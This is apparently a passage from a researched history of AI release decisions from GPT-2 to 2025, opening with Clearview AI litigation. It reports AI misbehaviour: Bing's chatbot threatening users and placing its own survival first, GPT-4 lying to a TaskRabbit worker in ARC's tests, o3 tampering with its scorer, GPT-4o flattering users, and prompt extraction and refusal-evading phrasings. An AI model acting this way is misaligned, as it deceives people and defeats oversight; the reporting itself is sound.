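The American Civil Liberties Union's 2022 lawsuit under the Illinois law ended in a settlement that bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless they comply with that law. Clearview also agreed not to sell to police in Illinois for a period and to let the state's residents opt out. It paid $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs but no damages, and one of its lawyers called the settlement a "huge win". Clearview has since sold to government agencies and their contractors. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that its customers include the federal immigration enforcement agency.

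A larger case, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in the database, is still open. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 the two sides agreed that the victims would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was ever sold or listed on a stock exchange. Oddly, this meant the victims would profit from the growth of the business they were suing. Those from Illinois would get ten shares each, those from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. None of the eight people who had originally represented the victims accepted the deal. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

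A judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court threw it out on 13 July 2026. Hamilton objected only that nobody had represented the people who would get just one share. He saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity, or with letting Clearview keep collecting images of faces, since the company was unlikely to give up its whole business model and a trial might have used up its money.

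Regulators abroad have been tougher on paper, with those in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fining Clearview between €20 million and €30.5 million. Clearview says European law does not apply to it because it has no customers in Europe. British tribunals are testing that argument. Britain's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. One tribunal overturned the order in 2023, but a higher one sided with the Commissioner in 2025.

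The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argued that the law does not apply to it because its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, and that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replied that serving foreign police forces does not exempt a company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

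Facebook paid far more than Clearview for doing less. It ended its photo-tagging feature in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates. In July 2024 its parent company, Meta, still agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the feature, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. Texas could collect that much because Meta had the money. Clearview's lack of money has so far been one of its best defences, and the appeals court treated it as a reason to accept a weak settlement.

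## Language models withheld and released, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It can write an essay or hold a conversation by doing this repeatedly. In early 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products, thought its best language model might be too dangerous to publish. Four years later OpenAI, Microsoft and Google released much more capable models within weeks of one another. OpenAI was at or near the front throughout, so its lead alone cannot explain why it moved slowly in 2019 and hurried in 2022.

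### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on every standard test listed, and that it wrote a reasonable passage on a familiar subject about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code.

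At first OpenAI set no date for releasing the full model. In May it switched to a staged release, and published larger versions over the following months. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. (OpenAI later recounted the smaller models and gave slightly higher figures.)

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 8% |
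| May | 345 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 762 million | 51% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Before each release, OpenAI looked at how people were using the models already out, how easily someone could get convincing text from the next one, and how soon other groups would have their own. It decided that the 345-million-parameter version was safe enough to release partly because many groups could already build something similar. Meanwhile, it gave the two largest versions to selected AI and security researchers, and published about 250,000 text samples from each model so that others could work on detecting such text.

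OpenAI said from the start that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and it never claimed a long lead. It hoped that withholding the full GPT-2 model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### What OpenAI learned by waiting

*How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's August report, says that after six months OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. It also says that readers could find GPT-2's text as credible as *New York Times* articles. This slightly overstates the result of a study by Cornell University researchers, in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had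 still seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it considered the detector too unreliable to use on its own.

These findings are only partly reassuring, because people struggle to recognise machine-written text and a careful propagandist might have used GPT-2 undetected. The public also had only the weaker versions until November. But the partnerships did provide measurements where there had been only guesses. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI thought both the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating.

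By August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which had also chosen a staged release. Two graduate students at Brown University published theirs on 22 August, after using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's lead was therefore about six months, and for the last two and a half months of its staged release anyone could download an equivalent model elsewhere.

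Critics had attacked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model from the first day. Some thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and that academics couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. Others compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made people distrust photographs without ruining public life. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The lack of visible harm afterwards supports the critics, but OpenAI could not have known about it in February, and the delay set other researchers back by only a few months.

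The better criticism of staged release is that the developer controls it. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford University pointed out that outside testers may keep quiet about a model's faults if the developer can take away their access, and suggested that a neutral board choose the testers instead. Staging also fails if the model leaks before its planned release. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

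OpenAI could delay GPT-2 without losing customers because it was selling nothing, and when replications appeared it finished the release. That year Askell and colleagues, all three at OpenAI, defined responsible development to include a willingness to delay a release. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and in June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, only as a paid service on its own computers. This arrangement let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off offenders, but it also protected a product that OpenAI was now selling.

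### Google keeps LaMDA inside

Google had at least as good a claim as OpenAI to lead the field. In 2017 its researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying all the models in this section. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena that could talk about almost anything. It demonstrated Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind these chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let the public try them, or at least to share one with outside researchers. Executives refused because the technology did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Their concern had some basis, since Google's own researchers had reported in January 2022 that extra training and access to a search engine made LaMDA safer and more accurate, but still not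 as safe or accurate as people. That June, an engineer named Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him, but the episode showed that a fluent chatbot could strongly affect even someone who knew how it worked.

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Its search business took in $162 billion in 2022, mostly from advertisements beside lists of links, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have left less room for ads. After ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, replied that the company had far more reputation to lose than a start-up if it gave people wrong information, according to CNBC. Safety and self-interest both gave Google reason to withhold LaMDA, so an outsider can't tell which of them led to the decision.

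In August 2022 Google began letting small numbers of people try LaMDA in an app that confined it to a few narrow tasks, such as describing an imaginary place. De Freitas and Shazeer, two of the people who knew most about the technology, had already left because of Google's caution. Their new company, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

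Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people credited with the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic in 2021. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that the company meant to put safety first, but its founders believed this required it to build advanced models itself. An article reposted by the Barrington Hills Observer (2023) describes a string of such departures, each led by people worried about AI, and argues that every split added a competitor and sped up the field.

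Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, says the company did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating new abilities, so it decided to use Claude for safety research first. It says Anthropic was now releasing Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

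By this account, Anthropic was ahead of everything the public could use and chose to wait. Anthropic published the account itself, in the month it started selling Claude. It was also small, and might have struggled to serve a large public in 2022 anyway. Still, by waiting it gave up the chance to introduce the world to chatbots, and another company did so instead. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for waiting until someone else had released a similarly capable product.

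Anthropic released Claude to selected customers on 14 March 2023 and its successor, Claude 2, to the general public that July. Anthropic's lead was only over public models, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, though most people did not know it.

### Thirteen days to ChatGPT

OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023. In mid-November 2022, its executives told staff to release a chatbot first, using an older model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later, on 30 November. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some executives had worried that a rival would upstage GPT-4 with its own chatbot, and had hoped that users' reactions would help them improve GPT-4.

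A Reuters investigation from June 2026, carried in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, names the rival. According to four people, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing one. Both reports rely on unnamed people, but they agree closely on the timing. If they are right, Anthropic's restraint worked badly in one respect. Anthropic held Claude back to avoid encouraging a race, but OpenAI hurried anyway because it knew Claude existed and could be released at any time.

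Askell and colleagues had listed conditions that help companies hold back together, including trust between developers and a limited loss for any company that holds back when others do not. Neither condition held in late 2022. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction, and each company knew the other could release a chatbot within weeks.

OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT even though it was ahead of its rivals. It already had a much better model, GPT-4, which no other company clearly matched in public until early 2024, when Google opened Gemini Ultra to subscribers and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. But this lead did not guarantee that OpenAI would have the first popular chatbot, because a rival could have got there first with a weaker model, as OpenAI itself did.

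It is less clear that OpenAI thought much was at stake. Some of its employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people used it within five days. According to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Executives may have wanted only to avoid the embarrassment of coming second. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the enormous market that ChatGPT revealed, so the company could not have been racing for it.

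OpenAI did not tell its board either, although the board belonged to a non-profit whose job was to supervise the company. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner said in 2024 that board members had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She repeated this under oath in a video deposition played at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that another former member, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch.

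Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed strongly with Toner's recollection of events. In OpenAI's defence, the launch looked minor at the time, because customers had been building products on versions of GPT-3.5 for months and ChatGPT only added a free, friendlier interface. OpenAI had checked the launch as if only the model mattered, but the interface turned out to matter more.

Rivals responded within weeks. By 21 December, according to *The New York Times*, Google's managers had declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. In January the paper reported that Google had proposed in an internal presentation to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to create a faster route through its ethics reviews. Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. The Chinese company Baidu said on 7 February that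 it would release a chatbot in March. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone understood how they behaved.

### Microsoft puts GPT-4 into Bing

Microsoft had been a distant second to Google in web search for more than a decade, with about 3% of the world market. Its investment in OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4, which it first saw in the summer of 2022. Microsoft suddenly had a lead in the technology it thought would decide the competition in search. It had a strong reason to use that lead quickly, because Google had talented researchers and would not stay behind for long.

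On 7 February 2023, Microsoft unveiled a version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the event that the race had started that day. He told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Neuron Makers' *Code Red* opens its account of these months with that remark. Microsoft had little to lose in search. It told investors that each percentage point it gained in the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year, whereas Google stood to lose money on every search if chatbots made each answer more expensive.

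Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued in an internal email that *The New York Times* published in April that the first company to introduce a product in a new field wins in the long term just because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. He concluded that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that Microsoft could fix later. Studies of other industries do not support such an extreme claim about first-mover advantage.

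Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on some of the public in India. It used the model in some of its late 2022 tests of a chatbot code-named Sydney, which it had been trying out there since late 2020, at first with older models. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review such releases, but the board had not yet evaluated the model, according to testimony in Musk's lawsuit. When a former OpenAI employee described the episode in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then checked and admitted that a few had.

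The tests might have served as a warning. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude and dismissive. Nobody has shown that this conversation involved GPT-4, but the user had described the problem that made Bing notorious three months later.

### The chatbot's threats

Within days of the launch, testers posted alarming conversations. Bing told one user that the year was 2022 and called him unreasonable for disagreeing. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him. It replied that he was a threat to its security and that, if it had to choose, it would probably put its own survival before his. It told a philosopher, Seth Lazar, that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the message. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of *The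 New York Times*, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Bing could not carry out any of these threats, and how such chatbots work partly explains them. The model generates each reply as a likely continuation of the whole conversation so far. If a conversation has become hostile or romantic, the most likely continuation is often hostile or romantic too, so a small oddity early on can grow with every exchange. Microsoft said that Bing could become confused in sessions of 15 or more questions and sometimes copied the user's tone.

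On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, which ended conversations before they could drift very far. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and by June it allowed 30 and 300. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that nobody could have discovered such behaviour in a laboratory. That is doubtful, because testers could easily have held long conversations before the launch if anyone had thought to. The repair took only days, so a short delay would probably have been enough to find the fault and limit conversations from the beginning.

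Microsoft gained surprisingly little from being first to add a chatbot to a search engine. Few people changed search engines for it, and Bing's share of searches was still between 3% and 4% a year later, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Being first seems to have helped OpenAI a great deal, since ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by then even though OpenAI had launched it with almost no publicity.

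### Bard's expensive first answer

Google knew that Microsoft was about to announce something, and on 6 February, the day before the Bing event, it announced its own chatbot, Bard. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had kept from the public for nearly two years. It was not ready for release, so Google published an advertisement showing how it would work. In the advertisement, a user asked Bard which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004.

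Reuters reported the astronomy mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Investors were probably also reacting to Microsoft, which had just shown a working product, and to a Google presentation in Paris that morning that had offered little new. But Google had missed an error in its own advertisement that a quick search would have caught, and its employees complained on internal message boards that the announcement was rushed.

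Google announced Bard more hastily than it released it. The company asked staff across its divisions to test Bard during February and opened it to the public on 21 March, but only through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Even so, *The New York Times* reported that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had recommended against the release because they thought Bard's statements could be inaccurate and dangerous. The head of their group changed their document before it went to senior managers. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks, and that Google had limited the danger by calling Bard an experiment.

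By this time Google was following OpenAI, whatever its researchers had in the lab. It had held back an early chatbot for safety reasons, then hurriedly released Bard, which users generally found weaker than ChatGPT. The delay had not given Google a safer product to release, because it had spent the time on research and narrow demonstrations and had never prepared LaMDA for the public.

### What the forecasters told OpenAI about GPT-4

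OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, with a long document about its dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* includes a short passage on what the company called "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would set off a race. OpenAI had three consequences in mind: lower safety standards, the spread of bad habits through the industry, and the earlier arrival of more dangerous AI. It wrote that this was one reason why it had spent six months on safety work before the launch. (An early copy of the document has eight months. OpenAI had begun its preparations in early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch.)

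OpenAI also asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold GPT-4 would affect certain measurable signs of an accelerating race. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received in 2020. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet may not help much when a product gives ordinary people a striking new ability, a description that fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it.

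According to a separate evaluation, GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by raising demand abroad for competing products. OpenAI called all these methods experimental and published neither the forecasters' numbers nor the signs they had been asked about. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a delay would have slowed the race.

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on the day it announced the model, rather than waiting another six months, and opened a waiting list for developers. Its president, Greg Brockman, showed a large online audience how GPT-4 could turn a photograph of a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. The release was more heavily publicized than that of GPT-3, which had arrived with a research paper and a waiting list. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training data and methods secret, citing both competition and safety. That probably slowed imitation a little,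 although rivals could still see what such a model could do. The Chicago physicists who wanted to delay the first demonstration of the atomic bomb in 1945 had worried about the same kind of disclosure.

The six months of safety work also delayed public use of GPT-4 by less than it seems. Microsoft revealed on launch day that Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along, so many people had been using the model for five weeks before OpenAI published its findings about the risks.

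OpenAI could have had respectable reasons for going ahead. The forecasters predicted one effect of a delay and did not weigh it against other considerations. By March 2023 ChatGPT had already started the race, Google was days from opening Bard, and withdrawing GPT-4 from Bing would have been awkward. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing advice it had not followed. But a six-month delay would have harmed it less than it may have feared, because in September 2023 no rival had yet released a model as good. The delay might also have slowed those rivals, since they would have had less to imitate and less reason to hurry.

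OpenAI could not know that in March. Google had published impressive results from PaLM, a very large model, the previous spring, and it was reasonable to expect something better to follow. As with the missile gap, the leader seems to have had more time than it could safely assume.

### What the extra months did for GPT-4

OpenAI reported that, after safety work, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of prompts designed to provoke offensive text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. On questions that test for common misconceptions, the finished model was right about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as an earlier version. OpenAI still described its models as brittle, and users soon found phrasings that got past the refusals.

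The tests for more exotic dangers were incomplete. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather money and other resources without human help. ARC gave the model a small program that let it run code and plan in steps, and set it tasks such as tricking a particular person into revealing a password. In one test, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When he asked whether it was a robot, it told him it had a vision impairment. ARC still found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own.

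ARC tested early versions of GPT-4, which were limited partly by weaker problem-solving and by the length of text they could handle. The version OpenAI released was better at both. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on particular tasks, as a determined user might. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could judge the risk reliably until ARC had tested the final version and fine-tuned it, but launched the model first. ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. Nothing went wrong, because GPT-4 was far too weak to spread by itself. Six more months would have been ample time to finish the tests.

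Rivals did not copy the long preparation. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who was setting up his own AI company. No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google merged its two main AI research groups the same month to catch up faster. OpenAI itself sharply cut testing time in later years.

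### The case for releasing early and often

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's general argument for iterative deployment, under which it releases models sooner than a cautious company might. He argued that people and institutions need time to adapt to powerful AI, and that they adapt better to small steps than to one enormous one. They also learn more from using a model than from reading about it. If OpenAI had kept everything secret until it had built something extraordinary, the public would have had to make its first decisions about AI when mistakes would do the most harm.

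As a small example, New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 over worries about cheating, but by May the chancellor had decided that the block was a mistake and that pupils should learn to use it. It would have been hard to have this debate before people had seen ChatGPT.

Altman also argued that developing AI earlier could make its progress smoother. If laboratories waited for years while chips improved, they might later advance very suddenly by using all the added computing power at once. This argument is much more speculative because it assumes that chips would improve at about the same rate without the AI boom, and demand from AI companies has since become one of the main reasons for making more of them.

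The other half of the argument is that real use exposes faults that developers do not foresee. OpenAI had good evidence for this. It worried for years that people would use its models for political disinformation, but reported in 2022 that the misuse it detected included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It then used what it had learned from its released models, including the rushed ChatGPT, to make GPT-4 somewhat safer. Most of the requests it used to train GPT-4 to refuse came from existing customers, with their consent, and it trained the model to make fewer factual errors partly with ChatGPT answers that users had marked as wrong.

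But the argument supports gradual release better than it supports what happened in the winter of 2022. OpenAI took nearly nine months to publish GPT-2 in stages. It released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, with Bing and the announcement of Bard in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. If a developer wants society to adapt between steps, it has to leave time between them, and competing developers cut that time first.

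Developers could also have learned much of this from fewer users. OpenAI's partners learned a good deal about GPT-2 while the public had only the smaller versions, and a few thousand people chatting with Bing for an hour each would have found that it threatened users. More users find rarer faults, but feedback helps only if somebody acts on it before the next launch, and Microsoft did not act in time on the complaint from India.

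The most serious difficulty is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations within days, and the people Bing had offended were no worse off. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might do harm before the developer noticed. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, a forum post on OpenAI's later model, says that iterative deployment has worked so far but concedes that it may suit more dangerous models less well. Altman had also conceded in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. He did not say what evidence would show this, or who would decide. In 2026 developers began to restrict some of their most capable models to selected users.

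## Shorter testing and safety policies tied to rivals, 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two years later, people who tested its new models said they had only days. Over the same period the leading companies published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs given its abilities. In theory a framework protects testing from commercial pressure, because the company makes its promise before it knows how hard it will be to keep. But by early 2026 the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allowed safeguards to depend on what rivals did.

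### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 that could also hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. OpenAI probably still had the best public model, but only by a small margin. In March, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had briefly overtaken GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users choose the better of two anonymous answers.

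GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy published in December 2023. According to a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, the company's leaders set the launch date first, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI also invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. The testers completed their evaluations in a single week, although employees complained. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

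OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised to allow more time in future. A member of the testing team gave a fuller defence, saying that a week was enough, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start. In April it had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

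The fallback is a better answer than the week of testing, because it meant a bad result would not force executives to choose between releasing a dangerous model and missing the date. But it worked only if the testers could recognise a bad result in time, and the group that advised OpenAI's leaders on safety had been warned that it would have little time to study the results. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their work, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety document, published in August, three months after the launch, rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion and low for everything else. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a medium-risk model, so a longer test might not have changed the decision.

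### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. That evening Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

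Leaders rarely admit so openly that a follower has changed their timetable, but it is hard to tell which releases Altman meant. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. This was roughly on schedule, since he had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would arrive in about two weeks. DeepSeek more likely influenced OpenAI's decision to give o3-mini to free ChatGPT users, who had not had a reasoning model before. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for its highest-paying subscribers. It published the tool's safety document on 25 February and said it had run safety tests before the first launch.

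OpenAI's real lead was longer than the comparison of R1 with o1 suggested, because in December 2024 it had announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model that it had not yet released. Even so, Altman told Reddit users on 31 January 2025 that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". In February he said that OpenAI would not release o3 as a separate model, but he changed his mind in April, and o3 came out on the 16th. He said the reason was the difficulty of finishing GPT-5, and did not mention DeepSeek.

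### From months to days

Less than a week before o3 came out, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to do their work. One tester called the shortened testing "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Another, who had worked on GPT-4, told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

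Shorter testing put slower tests such as fine-tuning at risk. A finished model refuses most dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a biological weapon learns little about how much help it could give. Fine-tuning gets round the refusals, but it requires custom data and outside experts. ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4, and in December 2023 OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models. But The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI had done so only with older, less capable ones. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models.

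The newspaper also reported that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model from before its training ended. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and credited automated tests for much of the time saved.

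Automation is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, because a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days later, made the same case. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It would run automated tests on every model the policy covered, and add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and work by outside experts, when its safety advisers asked for them. But automated tests mostly find what somebody has already thought to look for, so they could easily miss abilities like those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

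METR, the non-profit that grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4, confirmed that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. Even so, it caught the model cheating in 1% to 2% of task attempts, for instance by tampering with the program that scored its work.

Windows Central described the shorter tests as an attempt by OpenAI to maintain its lead, and named DeepSeek as one of the new threats. Whether OpenAI still had a lead in April 2025 is debatable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had just reached first place on Chatbot Arena by a wide margin, but OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, almost ready.

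Anthropic also had trouble keeping to its own testing schedule. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the maximum interval between full rounds from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). That gave testers more time per round but also let a model improve for longer between rounds.

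### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days let anyone use it for free. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised to publish this kind of information about its most capable models, first to the White House in 2023 and again at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

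Tulsee Doshi, who ran the product side of Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model, considered the release experimental, and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, which critics called thin, and a fuller account later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

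There is no public evidence that Google skipped its tests. The delay in publishing mattered because outsiders could not check the tests during the model's first three weeks. Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for the delay, since anybody could use it. Google had trailed OpenAI since ChatGPT appeared, and it published late just as it moved ahead.

### The update that flattered its users

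On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT that praised almost everything. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, both unusually detailed for a company describing its own mistake.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, other programs score them, and the model changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a new score based on how often ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this seemingly sensible score could reward agreement.

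A useful training signal can do harm. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from OpenAI's main score and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main score alone. But if the users' score counts for 40% of the total, the honest answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours flattery. OpenAI thought that its new signal had similarly weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery, and that other changes that looked harmless separately may have added to the effect.

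OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the model's behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly about harm by malicious users, so of little use here |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly "off" |
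| Test for flattery | None |

The expert testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people had a vague feeling about it. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the trial had also shown users were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

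By Sunday 27 April the complaints were clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

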